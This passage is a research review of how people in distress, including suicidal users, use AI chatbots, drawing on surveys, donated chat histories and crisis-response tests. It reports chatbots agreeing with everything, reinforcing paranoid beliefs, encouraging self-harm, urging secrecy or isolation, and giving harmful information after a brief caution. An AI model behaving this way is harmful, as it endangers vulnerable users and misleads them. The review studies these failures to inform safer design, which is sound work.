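Believing that one is a burden may be the more important of the two for suicide risk. When *Childhood trauma and suicidal behavior risk* tested both in one statistical model, only this belief remained associated with risk. The study measured everything at a single point in time, so it can't show that the belief came before the risk.

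If the theory is right, the people most at risk have a special reason to prefer a chatbot, because they can't burden it. Varadarajan and colleagues suggest how this preference could reinforce itself. Experiments in non-crisis settings have found that people underestimate how willing others are to help and overestimate how much trouble helping is. Someone who confides in a chatbot each time gets relief but never finds out whether a friend would have minded. They go on believing they are a burden, and the chatbot remains the easiest place to go.

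This is a hypothesis, and the survey didn't test it. The survey asked only about something like not wanting to worry a sister on a particular evening, which is much milder than believing that she would be better off if you were dead. Some people are also right to expect a bad reaction. One person in the study by Ajmani and colleagues was LGBTQ+, had not come out to family or friends, and lived in what they called a homophobic area.

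### How people say it goes

Most users say the conversations help. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 75 per cent found them helpful or relieving often or very often, while 3 per cent said they were harmful, destabilising or made things worse that often. In Belgium, 79 per cent of the public sample called them rather or very helpful, and 11 per cent reported a negative experience, such as feeling misunderstood or flattered. One participant in the American survey, who was in therapy twice a week after a hospital stay, used AI to sort out their thoughts before sessions, because otherwise most of the session was spent finding the problem.

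These numbers probably make chatbots look more helpful than they are. People who tried one, disliked it and stopped are less likely to answer a call for users, and Varadarajan's survey excluded anyone who had stopped more than a year earlier. People who died could not be surveyed either. Neither team followed symptoms over time, so the results can't show whether people who felt better after a conversation went on to get better.

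The German patients were less positive, rating the experience 59 out of 100 on average. They gave average ratings of 72 for how understandable the replies were and 50 for how much they trusted them. Of the 197 who answered a question about crises, 121 had used a chatbot in a personal crisis, and 82 of those (68 per cent) said it had not helped. By contrast, 79 per cent of the people who described a crisis to Ajmani and colleagues were satisfied.

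Much of this gap may come from who answered and which answers they could give. Ajmani's team recruited volunteers through the website and newsletter of Mental Health America, an advocacy group, and asked about the one occasion they remembered best. The German clinic would tend to see people whose problems had persisted, whatever they had tried. Its questionnaire offered only "helpful" or "not helpful", so a patient who had found the chatbot slightly comforting had to pick one. Ajmani's team defined a crisis as an overwhelming emotional state that disrupts normal functioning, while the clinic let patients decide what counted as one. Only four of Ajmani's 53 accounts described active suicidal thoughts. The German result is still a useful corrective, because its patients had not volunteered as satisfied users.

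People who are satisfied with a chatbot can also have had worrying replies from it. Varadarajan's team asked participants whether, in a year of use, a chatbot had ever done any of three things that might facilitate harm, and 54 per cent reported at least one. The most common was reinforcing a belief that the participant considered ungrounded, paranoid or unrealistic (46 per cent), followed by encouraging or normalising a harmful behaviour (28 per cent). Fourteen per cent said that a chatbot had discouraged them from talking to other people or suggested keeping something secret. The 54 per cent includes participants who said this had happened only "rarely", so most replies could still have been harmless.

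Exposure rose with the severity of people's problems. It was 44 per cent among those without active suicidal thoughts in the past year, 67 per cent among those with them, and 90 per cent among the 21 people with a recent inpatient stay. The last figure is imprecise because the group is so small (95 per cent confidence interval roughly 71 to 97 per cent), but even the lower end of that range is well above the rate in the first group.

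The team then compared participants who had had suicidal thoughts in the past year, passive or active, with those who had not. They measured each gap as a standardised difference, *d*, which is the difference between the group averages divided by the spread of individual answers. The suicidal group scored higher for harm-facilitating replies (*d* = 0.57), reliance on AI (0.47), harmful or destabilising experiences (0.42) and emotional attachment (0.35). A *d* of 0.57 means that a randomly chosen person from the suicidal group would report more exposure to harm-facilitating replies than one from the other group about two times in three. The team found no significant difference on any measure of benefit. A survey of this size could miss a small one, but nothing suggests that suicidal users benefited more from the conversations in a way that offset the greater harms.

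Exposure had almost no correlation with how often participants used AI for support (*r* = 0.07, where 0 is no relation and 1 a perfect one), so heavier use probably doesn't explain why people with worse problems reported more of it. People in severe distress may say things that are harder to answer safely, which would make each conversation riskier. They may also remember or interpret replies more negatively, or bad replies may have made some of them worse. The researchers can't separate these explanations because they surveyed participants only once, asking them to recall 12 months, and never saw the conversations.

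Suicidal users also got less of the help they particularly needed. Staying safe from suicidal or self-harm urges was very or extremely important to 107 participants, and 65 of them (61 per cent) said AI often or almost always helped with it. Of the eight goals the team asked about, this had the largest gap between how much it mattered and how often AI helped.

Of the chatbot behaviours studied, agreeing with everything had the strongest association with bad outcomes, such as feeling worse or more alone (*r* = 0.39), followed closely by giving generic or repetitive replies (*r* = 0.37). Both figures allow for distress, active suicidal thoughts, frequency of use and other factors. Among participants, 74 per cent had encountered a chatbot that agreed with everything. Reliance was more closely associated with chatbots acting like a human therapist, promising confidentiality and encouraging the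 user to keep talking. About a fifth of participants scored at or above the midpoint of the reliance scale. A 21-year-old with recent suicidal thoughts wrote that they wanted to stop turning to an AI for support and sometimes felt worse just for doing so.

### What happens after a referral

In Varadarajan's survey, 89 per cent of participants had received a suggestion from a chatbot to seek professional or crisis support, and 80 per cent of those thought that a chatbot should make such suggestions. The suggestions had no detectable association with contacting a professional (odds ratio 1.09, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.66 to 1.86). However, most participants were already in care, and the interval is wide enough to include a worthwhile benefit or some harm.

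Suggesting a friend, relative or peer looked more promising, and was associated with twice the odds of contacting a trusted person (odds ratio 2.00, interval 1.34 to 3.49). It was even more strongly associated with contacting a professional than suggesting a professional was. The two questions appeared side by side with the same answer scale, so the wording probably does not explain the difference. But the suggestion may not have caused the contact. Someone with a close sister is likely to mention her, which prompts the chatbot to suggest calling her, and is also likely to call her anyway. An experiment that randomly varied the suggestion could settle this.

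None of the 53 people in the study by Ajmani and colleagues reported contacting a helpline after the conversation, even when the chatbot repeatedly recommended it. One grew frustrated with hearing about helplines and went to sleep. With a sample this small, a few per cent of people could still be calling. Sixty per cent did take some other constructive step: 22 per cent used a coping technique that the chatbot suggested, 20 per cent sought professional care and 18 per cent talked to a friend, relative or other peer. Ajmani and colleagues also cite evidence that helplines reduce immediate risk for the people who call them, but low uptake is a problem for chatbots, as it is for search engines that display helpline numbers.

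*Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 32 users and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals about chatbots that refuse to continue or refer people elsewhere. One user avoided 988, the American crisis line, because it had checked her location and a call might bring police to her door. Crisis lines can send emergency services without the caller's consent when they believe the danger is imminent. Another user felt patronised when a chatbot told him to see a doctor, because he could have thought of that himself.

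The professionals mostly supported referral anyway, because they thought nobody can predict how a person in crisis will react to a chatbot's own advice. One conceded that a bare phone number could feel as if "the AI is hanging up on them". A user who had been angry at such a referral later decided ChatGPT had been right, though he noted he lived ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre. The sample is very small, and the examples the team showed participants came from news reports and Reddit, where people mostly post about bad experiences.

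### The reply people say they want

Varadarajan and colleagues asked participants to rank six possible chatbot replies to an imagined user who says they are thinking about killing themselves and that part of them wants to do it. The favourite reply acknowledged what the person had said and then showed standard crisis resources. It ranked above showing the resources at once. Participants disagreed about connecting the person immediately to a human, which 22 per cent ranked first and 25 per cent ranked last.

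To score each ranking, the team split the replies into three that hand the person over to resources or a human and three that stay in the conversation, for instance by asking questions and then tailoring the help. They subtracted the average rank of the first set from that of the second. The score can run from +3, for someone who ranks all three handover replies above the others, to −3 for the reverse. It averaged +1.30 among participants without suicidal thoughts in the past year, +0.54 among those with them, and +0.07 among those with two or more markers of risk. The preference for handover was therefore weakest among the people clinicians would most want to hand over. Even so, those at highest risk did not reject handover on average, but ranked the two approaches almost equally.

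These participants may know something that others don't, perhaps from calling a helpline or spending time in a hospital. They may also fear the intervention that would keep them alive. Rankings of replies to an imaginary person can't show which of these is right, or what the same participants would want during a crisis.

Outside a crisis, participants rated honesty about uncertainty and limitations the most important of seven qualities (4.46 out of 5). They rated emotional warmth the least important, though it still scored 3.99. Of those who had come across a chatbot that agreed with everything, 68 per cent said it should not do so. Yet people who compare replies during training tend to prefer the agreeable ones, so users' stated preferences may differ from the replies they reward in the moment.

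Both users and professionals in the study by Tang and colleagues wanted something between a phone number and an open-ended chat. Users wanted the chatbot to ask what they meant before refusing, and to suggest resources that fit their town and circumstances. One professional suggested letting the person choose between a phone line and a text line, because even a small choice can remind people that they have some control. Ajmani's interviewees proposed that the chatbot help users name someone to talk to the next day or practise what to say. Neither team tested whether such replies lead more people to contact someone for help.

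## What records of real conversations contain

Saved chats show what users and chatbots wrote, while surveys depend on what people remember and are willing to report. Researchers outside the companies rarely get to see these chats. When they do, the chats come from public datasets, ordinary users who donated their histories, or people who say a chatbot harmed them. These groups of users are very different, so the same problem can appear far more often in one set of records than in another.

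### How much of the talk is about mental health

WildChat is a public collection of about 4.7 million conversations. To build it, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI gave people free use of OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data, if they agreed to share what they typed. These users are probably more technically minded than most, as *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) points out. They also knew that strangers might read their messages, which probably discouraged them from writing about wanting to die.

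McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, had a language model classify 620,699 of these conversations. Under a strict definition, which required a real person explicitly seeking help with a psychological problem, 1,317 of them (0.21 per cent) counted as mental health conversations. Under a broad definition, which included any conversation that touched on the subject, the number was 30,394 (4.90 per cent). A student's essay about depression would count only under the broad one. (The abstract describes the study as being about adolescents, but WildChat doesn't record users' ages.)

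Most of the broad figure could be false alarms. In a comparison with human reviewers on 370 conversations, the software wrongly flagged about 5 per cent of those that were not about mental health. At that rate, false alarms would account for nearly all of the 4.90 per cent. The check was small, however, and its results are also consistent with a false-alarm rate of 3 per cent, which would put the true share at about 2 per cent. The published accuracy figures also imply that about one in ten of the checked conversations concerned mental health, so the check may not have used the same cut-off as the main count. The study is good evidence that the definition matters, but it does not reliably measure how often people talk about mental health.

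WildChat is also a poor source for studying how a person's chatbot use changes over time. Nearly 95 per cent of its users have only one conversation in it (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, *Bowling with ChatGPT*, 2026). Researchers can link conversations only through scrambled internet addresses, which several people may share, so *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) treats its results about individual WildChat users with caution.

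Karnam's team paid 300 ChatGPT users in the United States and four European countries to request their chat histories and donate them, which produced 138,231 conversations. European data protection law lets people demand a copy of the data a company holds on them. Donors had written most of these messages without knowing that a researcher would read them. Mental health was the main topic of 5.7 per cent of the conversations. This category included relationship advice and emotional support as well as ways of coping with anxiety or depression. The donors were heavy users, since each needed at least 100 conversations to take part.

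*Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026), a larger donation study, used the same list of 40 topics and included lighter users. The researchers labelled 6,639 of 187,093 conversations (3.5 per cent) as being about mental health.

Much of this talk seems to be about ordinary troubles. *From Chatbots to Confidants* (2026), a seven-country survey, asked 1,343 chatbot users to share their latest message seeking emotional support, and 731 did. Willingness to share ranged from 67 per cent in the UK to 39 per cent in Germany. Only 267 of the messages (36.5 per cent) concerned mental wellbeing or relationships, mainly stress and anxiety, conflict with a partner, family and caring duties, loneliness, and trauma or mental illness. Another 158 were about productivity or general knowledge, 93 were about physical health, and the rest included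 filler text and refusals. The 612 people who shared nothing may well have withheld more painful messages.

### What more depressed users write, and what they get back

Sehgal's team could also connect the conversations to symptoms, because their 766 donors filled in the PHQ-8. The team recruited the donors through Prolific in spring 2026, from people in the US, the UK and Canada who used ChatGPT at least weekly. GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, labelled the conversations. A quarter of the donors (195) scored 10 or more, indicating probable depression. The last column gives the standardised difference, *d*, between these donors and the rest.

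| Measure | PHQ-8 below 10 | PHQ-8 of 10 or more | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health conversations | 3.1% | 5.7% | 0.36 |
| Conversations about problems with other people | 2.2% | 4.4% | 0.37 |
| Conversations about loneliness or isolation | 0.8% | 2.2% | 0.38 |
| Sustained self-blame, worthlessness or hopelessness | 0.7% | 2.0% | 0.45 |
| Seeking emotional support | 5.3% | 11.3% | 0.46 |
| Personal disclosure (1 to 5) | 1.48 | 1.71 | 0.42 |
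| Conversations between 11 pm and 5 am | 9.7% | 14.2% | 0.36 |
| "I", "me" and similar words per 1,000 | 25.3 | 30.8 | 0.29 |
| Absolutist words per 1,000 | 3.7 | 4.3 | 0.22 |
| Replies recommending a professional | 16.0% | 16.9% | 0.05 |
| Overall sycophancy of replies (1 to 5) | 3.83 | 3.86 | 0.08 |

(The figures for support-seeking and disclosure come from a subset with extra health conversations, so they overstate how common both were across all use.)

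The more depressed participants talked to ChatGPT about as often as the other group (a median of 101 conversations, against 106), but they spent a larger part of those conversations on personal trouble. Even so, only about 6 per cent of their conversations concerned mental health. A participant with 101 conversations and the group's average share would have had about six of these, typically spread over nearly a year. The groups also overlap heavily. Even for support-seeking, which has the largest *d*, a randomly chosen person from the more depressed group would score higher than one from the other group only about 63 per cent of the time.

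Earlier research on social media had linked depression to frequent use of "I" and of absolutist words such as "always" and "never", and both patterns appeared here. In the participants' own messages, though, depression was most strongly linked to "she" and "he" (*r* = 0.19), and the single word most closely associated with a high score was "her". Words about work were less common. This fits the finding that the more depressed group brought more of their problems with other people to ChatGPT.

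These findings would not let a company identify depressed users from their writing. The team's best model, trained on the participants' language, had an AUROC of 0.591, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At its default setting, the model missed about half of the participants with high scores. Of the people it flagged at that setting, 34 per cent had a high score, compared with 25 per cent of all participants.

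The PHQ-8 covers only the past two weeks, but a typical participant's history covered 13 months of activity. Someone who was depressed last year and has since recovered would therefore be in the less depressed group. When the team repeated the comparison using only the 14 days before the survey, the mental health shares were 6.7 and 3.2 per cent, a slightly larger gap than before. The language differences were no longer statistically significant, although there was much less text to compare.

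Most notably, ChatGPT recommended a professional at almost the same rate to both groups, although the more depressed participants disclosed more and sought support about twice as often. After the team adjusted for topic, model version and other factors, the gap was 2.6 percentage points, which could still be chance (*p* = 0.07). ChatGPT had no access to PHQ-8 scores, but the requests for support were in the conversations, so one might have expected more referrals for the group that made more of them.

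However, the referral figures can't show how ChatGPT answers people in serious distress, because they combine conversations about mental and physical health, and 71 per cent of those were about physical health. A referral also isn't always the right answer. Someone who wants help falling asleep before an exam, for example, may not need a doctor.

ChatGPT's replies to the more depressed group showed more uncritical agreement (1.58 against 1.42 on a five-point scale, *d* = 0.29), but this difference also disappeared after adjustment. So there is no good evidence that ChatGPT is more sycophantic towards depressed people than towards others in comparable conversations. Depressed people may still encounter more agreement in total, because they have more of the conversations in which ChatGPT tends to agree.

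Sehgal and colleagues did not check the software's labels against human judgement. Like the surveys, the study cannot show whether using ChatGPT affected anyone's symptoms. Because the PHQ-8 leaves out suicidal thoughts, the comparison provides no specific information about suicidal users.

### How chatbots answered suicidal messages

The most detailed evidence on those users comes from a very unusual group, the 19 people whose chat logs Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected for *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. All 19 had reported, or had relatives who reported, that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Some responded to a survey the team advertised on social media, in public announcements and by word of mouth. Others came through the Human Line Project, a support group for people who say AI has harmed them, and journalists referred a few. The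 team kept only logs that showed signs of delusional thinking. One of the 19 users died by suicide while exchanging messages with the chatbot.

The logs contain 391,562 messages. Where the model is identified, it is usually GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT for much of 2024 and 2025. A Google model labelled the messages using 28 categories. Two researchers then read all 81 messages it had flagged as suicidal and confirmed that 69 expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm, such as "I don't want to be here anymore." Only three of the 19 users sent five or more of these messages, so the results may largely describe a few people.

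For each of the 69, the team looked at the next three messages. The chatbot acknowledged the person's painful feelings in 66.2 per cent of cases. It discouraged self-harm, including by pointing to outside help, in 56.4 per cent, and encouraged or facilitated it in 9.9 per cent. These categories overlap because a reply can acknowledge someone's pain and also encourage self-harm.

The last figure amounts to about seven cases, and it may be too high. When the team checked the software's labels on a small sample of replies, most human reviewers agreed with only three of the ten it had labelled as facilitating self-harm. If the same held for the seven cases, about two would be labelled correctly. The software could be more accurate straight after a suicidal message, when the meaning is clearer, but the paper doesn't check those replies separately.

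The finding about missing responses is probably more reliable. In more than four in ten cases, the chatbot neither discouraged self-harm nor suggested outside help within the next three messages. Reviewers confirmed seven of the ten discouragement labels they checked, so the software probably counted too many replies as discouraging, and the true share of missing responses may be higher. In some of these cases, the chatbot might have given a helpline number earlier or later in the conversation.

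Moore's team sought out people whose conversations with chatbots had gone badly, so its percentages are not failure rates for chatbots in general. Lawyers and journalists who made other transcripts public, including those of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old ChatGPT user who died by suicide, also looked for such cases. These collections were unlikely to include conversations in which a chatbot talked someone out of self-harm.

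### A purpose-built chatbot for comparison

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,000 of users' conversations with Ash, the purpose-built mental health chatbot that former UK users had to replace. Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, backed the study and employs four of the six researchers.

Ash's makers trained the chatbot to provide crisis resources, and a separate classifier displays a banner when it detects risk in users' messages. To look for failures, the team had a language model search the conversations for suicidal thoughts or self-injury. Psychologists then read the 344 conversations that the model had flagged but the classifier had not, and confirmed such content in 80. In 77 of these, the chatbot had offered crisis resources, including to one user who wrote about self-harm in a private code. In the other three, users mentioned non-suicidal self-injury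 and got no crisis resources.

The paper puts the failure rate at 0.38 per cent by dividing those three failures by all 800 conversations that the language model flagged. But many of the flagged conversations were unrelated to self-harm. Among the 80 confirmed as related to it, the rate was 3.75 per cent, although these were the harder cases that had got past the classifier.

In a separate check, clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing the software's results. Six involved suicidal thoughts or self-injury, and Ash provided crisis resources in all six. The researchers conclude that failures probably occur in at most 0.5 per cent of all conversations, but most of those conversations carried no such risk. For conversations that do involve suicidal thoughts or self-injury, six successes out of six are compatible with a failure rate as high as 46 per cent.

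Ash still seems to have done much better than the chatbots in Moore's logs, but it is unclear how much of the difference comes from its design. Stamatis and colleagues counted a crisis resource anywhere in the conversation, while Moore and colleagues looked only at the next three messages. Ash's users had chosen a mental health product and agreed to share their data for research, whereas Moore's participants had become deeply involved in delusional conversations. Neither study measured whether people were safer afterwards.

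### From ordinary tasks to a confidant

Many people say they began confiding in a chatbot without planning to. Most interviewees in *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) first used chatbots for work, schoolwork or looking things up. Over time they began to ask about relationships, vent, or even try to diagnose themselves, and many did not notice the change as it happened.

In Karnam's data from donated chat histories, the share of donors who treated ChatGPT as a companion at least once in a month rose from around 40 per cent in May 2024 to nearly 70 per cent by mid-2025. Mental health was the topic of about a quarter of companion conversations, second only to roleplay. The share of donors who disclosed personal information rose from between 60 and 70 per cent early on to over 90 per cent.

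Measures of this kind can rise simply because people use ChatGPT more. Someone who sends 300 messages in a month is more likely to include at least one chatty or personal message than someone who sends 30. The share of each donor's exchanges that were companion-like is a better measure, and it rose less, from an average of 5.7 per cent to 9.1 per cent.

Karnam and colleagues tracked donors by calendar date, so their results reflect both donors' growing familiarity with ChatGPT and the effects of new models released during the study. Donors used humanlike forms of address, such as "you" and "please", at a fairly steady rate throughout. The share of ChatGPT's messages containing humanlike language, such as "I am glad", roughly doubled, from about 30 to 60 per cent. At least some of the shift towards companionship may therefore have started with the chatbot.

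There is better evidence that people in distress return to chatbots. Among participants with at least six months of activity, Sehgal's team found that the more depressed group had more months in which over 5 per cent of conversations concerned mental health. *Can I Trust My Body?* (2026) analyses 87 conversations that its first author had with ChatGPT over three years about panic and related health worries. The records show ChatGPT use in 31 of 43 panic episodes.

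One user in Moore's logs first asked for career advice, later made the chatbot their main place for working through spiritual and romantic matters, and eventually began planning a wedding with a character it was playing. Others started with screenwriting, physics or their own mental health, so not everyone began with an ordinary task. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), a further analysis of the same 19 logs, found that users had a strong but brief influence on what the chatbot wrote, while its influence on them lasted longer. This may help explain why people find it hard to leave a chatbot they confide in, but the analysis concerned delusional beliefs and may not apply to someone who is depressed. None of these studies measured how many people who start with an ordinary task end up confiding in the chatbot.

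### Whose conversations are missing

The donation studies recruited adults, and the average participant in Sehgal's study was 36. Teenagers are therefore almost absent from these records, although surveys show that many ask chatbots for mental health advice. Donors must also be willing to share private messages with researchers, and they can delete the worst ones first.

Long chat histories that include a crisis are especially hard to get. Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering Is Not Enough*, wanted to study how a chatbot supports someone in the months around a crisis. They found 281 eligible people who regularly discussed their lives with a chatbot, and used the histories of 22. They inserted invented crises into simulated conversations based on those histories, partly because collecting conversations about real crises could put vulnerable people at risk.

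Even a large study of donated conversations will include few in which the user is suicidal. At OpenAI's estimated rate of 0.15 per cent of users a week, a group of 766 would include about one person with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. Logs from harmed users contain more crises, but researchers can't tell from them how many similar conversations ended well. The companies hold both kinds of conversation, and Moore and colleagues want them to share anonymised records of harmful and borderline cases with independent researchers.

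## Tests of single replies to people at risk

Researchers who can't obtain records of real crises can write the messages themselves. In a single-reply test, they open a new conversation, send the chatbot one message from an imagined person at risk, and grade the answer. This takes little time and money, so a team can send the same message a hundred times to each of several chatbots and see how much the answers vary.

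### Who writes the messages and who grades the replies

Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, used 30 questions about suicide. Thirteen psychiatrists and psychologists had rated how much harm a direct answer to each could do, from very low (such as national statistics) to very high (how to make an attempt more likely to succeed). Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2026), in *Between Help and Harm*, took 2,046 messages from 12 public collections of counselling transcripts, forum posts and invented conversations. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of the 718 conversations in the third large test, *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026). The user sends one message in 299 of these conversations and three in nearly all the others, so DistressBench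 is only partly a test of single replies.

The tests also judge replies by different standards. Cantor's team recorded whether a reply directly answered the question. Arnaiz-Rodriguez's team scored replies from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate), using criteria that psychologists, practitioners and academics with experience of mental illness wrote for each type of crisis. In DistressBench, each conversation has its own checklist of about ten items, and a clinician decided how much each item should count. A polite refusal with a helpline number would look safe in Cantor's test, score about 3 in Arnaiz-Rodriguez's and lose many of the marks in DistressBench.

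Each team collected at least 30,000 replies, too many for people to read, so AI models did most of the grading and people checked a sample. How well graders agree depends on how much judgement the task requires. Two people who sorted 300 replies into direct and indirect answers agreed on 97.3 per cent of them, and the software matched the human verdict on 96.3 per cent. On the five-point scale, two experts' scores were within a point of each other 95 per cent of the time, and the software's scores were within a point of theirs 84 per cent of the time.

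The three clinicians who applied the DistressBench checklists agreed fairly well (a kappa of 0.64). A panel of three AI models agreed with the clinicians slightly better (0.73) than the clinicians agreed with each other. But the clinicians' agreement on whether they would send a given reply was close to chance (0.05). Experts can apparently agree that a reply includes a crisis line and still disagree about whether the reply is good.

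AI graders can also be lenient. In *Competency of Large Language Models in Evaluating Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation*, three older models rated 48 possible replies to suicidal people, and each scored at least three-quarters of them higher than expert suicidologists did. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues checked for this leniency. GPT-4o mini, the model they chose as grader, overrated replies about as often as it underrated them, whereas a Llama model they rejected overrated them five times as often.

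### Direct answers to dangerous questions

The 30 questions come from an earlier RAND test. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Answered High Risk Questions About Suicide, New Study Finds* dates the test to October 2024, so its results are out of date. The researchers put each question 100 times to GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. According to *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* (Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues, 2026), all three declined the very-high-risk questions, and ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very-low-risk ones. For the questions in between, the odds of a direct answer did not fall significantly as the risk rose.

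Cantor and colleagues repeated the questions in March 2026 with newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI (which makes Grok) and Meta (which makes Llama). They sent each chatbot every question 100 times through its consumer app and 100 times through its API, which developers use to build the model into their own products. The last column of the table gives the lowest and highest rates among the five consumer apps, calculated from the paper's results for each question.

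| Risk of answering | Direct answers, developer interface | Direct answers, consumer apps | Range across the five apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 100% | 99% | 97–100% |
| Low | 100% | 98% | 91–100% |
| Medium | 87% | 71% | 48–89% |
| High | 80% | 48% | 18–85% |
| Very high | 25% | 5% | 0–14% |

The apps behaved similarly when a question was plainly harmless or dangerous, but very differently on questions in between. Grok's app gave direct answers to high-risk questions 18 per cent of the time, and Gemini's did so 85 per cent of the time. The same app could also respond differently when asked the same question again. ChatGPT's app directly answered one medium-risk question 49 times out of 100.

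Some of the variation in replies to medium-risk questions is reasonable. These questions include requests for advice about the user's own suicidal thoughts, which a good chatbot should answer, as well as questions about obtaining dangerous things. A direct answer can also be responsible. Among direct answers to high- and very-high-risk questions, 74 per cent of those from the apps and 64 per cent of those from the developer interface included a crisis referral.

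Elbarbary and colleagues reviewed 11 studies and report that chatbots consistently agreed with experts at the lowest and highest levels of risk. Two of the studies they cite fit this pattern poorly. In one, an early version of ChatGPT badly underestimated the risk of a suicide attempt in high-risk cases. In the other, three chatbots rated the most urgent cases among military veterans too low and the least urgent too high. In both studies, the chatbots were assessing a described patient, not answering a question. The evidence that chatbots respond well at the extremes of risk comes mainly from one research group's 30 questions.

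The gap between the apps and the developer interfaces is easier to interpret because the questions were the same. On one very-high-risk question, Claude gave a direct answer in all 100 attempts through the developer interface and in none through its app. Unlike the other chatbots, Gemini gave direct answers slightly more often in its app overall (77 per cent against 71). Companies can add instructions and filters to their apps, but Cantor's team couldn't tell which of these made the difference, and OpenAI and Meta do not publish the standing instructions they use.

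The team tested the developer interface without any standing instructions. Results for a homework helper or video game built on one of these models would probably fall between the two columns, depending on what its developer added. Researchers often test only the developer interface because it is convenient, but this can make a consumer chatbot look more dangerous than it is. The October 2024 test used cloud services for developers to access at least ChatGPT and Claude, although headlines presented its results as what ChatGPT tells people.

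### Hints and indirect requests

Many people in danger don't say so. They ask a factual question that a student or a novelist might also ask, or they mention a loss and then make a request that would be harmless from anyone else.

Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues found this to be a recurring weakness in all five models they tested. Across the whole test, the share of replies scored as harmful ranged from 0.26 per cent for GPT-5 nano to 2.79 per cent for Grok 4 Fast. These averages are low partly because 60 per cent of the messages did not involve a crisis. Each model answered the 139 messages about self-harm three times, and the harmful share of those replies was 17.5 per cent for Grok 4 Fast, 4.8 per cent for Llama 4 Scout, 2.9 per cent for GPT-4o mini and 1.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2. GPT-5 nano stayed at or below 1.2 per cent in every category. The grader was not accurate enough for a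 difference between 2 and 3 per cent to mean much, but Grok's rate is probably too high to be a grading error. All five models date from 2025 or earlier.

The worst replies from Grok and Llama often opened with a brief caution and then gave the harmful information. A frightened person could take the caution as a sign that the rest is safe.

Failure to recognise a crisis does not fully explain these results, because GPT-4o mini could detect risk when asked to but did not reliably use that ability in conversation. The team also used it to sort messages by type of crisis, and it agreed with the experts at least as well as they agreed with each other. Yet without an instruction to look for danger, it could respond to a message it had itself labelled as self-harm with a neutral list of facts.

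In *Artificial Intelligence and mental health* (2026), Medvedeva, Boyko and colleagues tested how chatbots respond to indirect wording. They gave ChatGPT, DeepSeek, the Russian chatbots YandexGPT and GigaChat, and the companion chatbot Character.AI three series of requests, which suggested an eating disorder, delusions and covert suicidal intent. None of the chatbots recommended a psychiatrist in any series. In the suicide scenario, all five expressed sympathy and some recognised the plan, but one that recognised it still supplied the information requested. The short abstract covers one scenario per problem and gives no count of repeated attempts, so it shows that such failures happen but not how often. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes longer role plays by the company Mpathic, in which leading chatbots also struggled with subtle signs, though they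 mostly avoided dangerous answers.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, an advocacy group that campaigns for stricter rules on technology companies, published a test of ChatGPT in 2025. Its researchers posed as 13-year-olds and asked about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. In a larger run of such prompts, the group classed more than half of 1,200 replies as harmful. It designed the prompts to find failures, judged the replies itself and combined the three subjects in one figure. OpenAI has since replaced the models involved. The test still showed that a stated age did not reliably protect a young user at the time.

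### Recognising a crisis and acting on it

TIME reported in October 2026 that chatbots are good at spotting distress but often fail to refer users to resources (Nix, *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, 2026). The article appears to be based on DistressBench, which came out the same month and has the same central finding.

Rein and colleagues tested 25 models, many of them from 2026. The best, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, scored 88.4 per cent of the available marks, and the median model scored 71.4 per cent. The Claude and Gemini models scored between 67 and 72 per cent. Replies that clinicians edited using the checklist scored 98.7 per cent. This shows that the standard is achievable, but not that clinicians would meet it without the checklist. The table breaks down the scores by what the reply should do.

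| Part of the checklist | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid shaming or lecturing | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoid harmful suggestions | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Respond with compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognise the distress | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Give suitable crisis resources | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| Offer steps that reduce distress | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Make clear it is not a clinician | 8.3% | 84.6% |

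(The last row carries only about 5 per cent of the marks. It appears in most checklists because the software that drafted them included it every time.)

In 35.3 per cent of conversations where a model had fully recognised the crisis, its final reply missed at least one resource or safety step that the clinician wanted. "Frequently fail to refer" is too strong a description of this result. The team examined 200 of the conversations with a missing step and found that 94.5 per cent included some encouragement to contact a person or service, and 82 per cent included it in the final reply. So about 2 per cent of all fully recognised crises had no such suggestion at any point, and about 6 per cent had none in the final reply. More often, the chatbot gave general advice to seek help when the clinician wanted a particular crisis line or safety measure.

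Models scored about the same on average when the imagined user was planning to harm themselves (70.0 per cent) as when the user was only thinking about it (70.5 per cent). Conversations about non-suicidal self-injury had the lowest average of the 23 types, at 62.8 per cent. DistressBench has no separate category for depression, but it covers related topics, and models scored 75.1 per cent on low self-worth and 68.5 per cent on loneliness and isolation.

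To find out why models leave things out, the team showed 22 of them their own replies beside ones that met a criterion they had missed. In cases accounting for 85 per cent of the lost marks, the model could tell which reply met the criterion but still preferred its own. The models therefore seem to have learned a different standard for a good reply, and most omissions do not come from misunderstanding what the clinicians wanted. In some of these cases, the models argued that leaving out the resource was right. They may sometimes be correct, since the clinicians agreed so little about whole replies.

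### Refusals and stock replies

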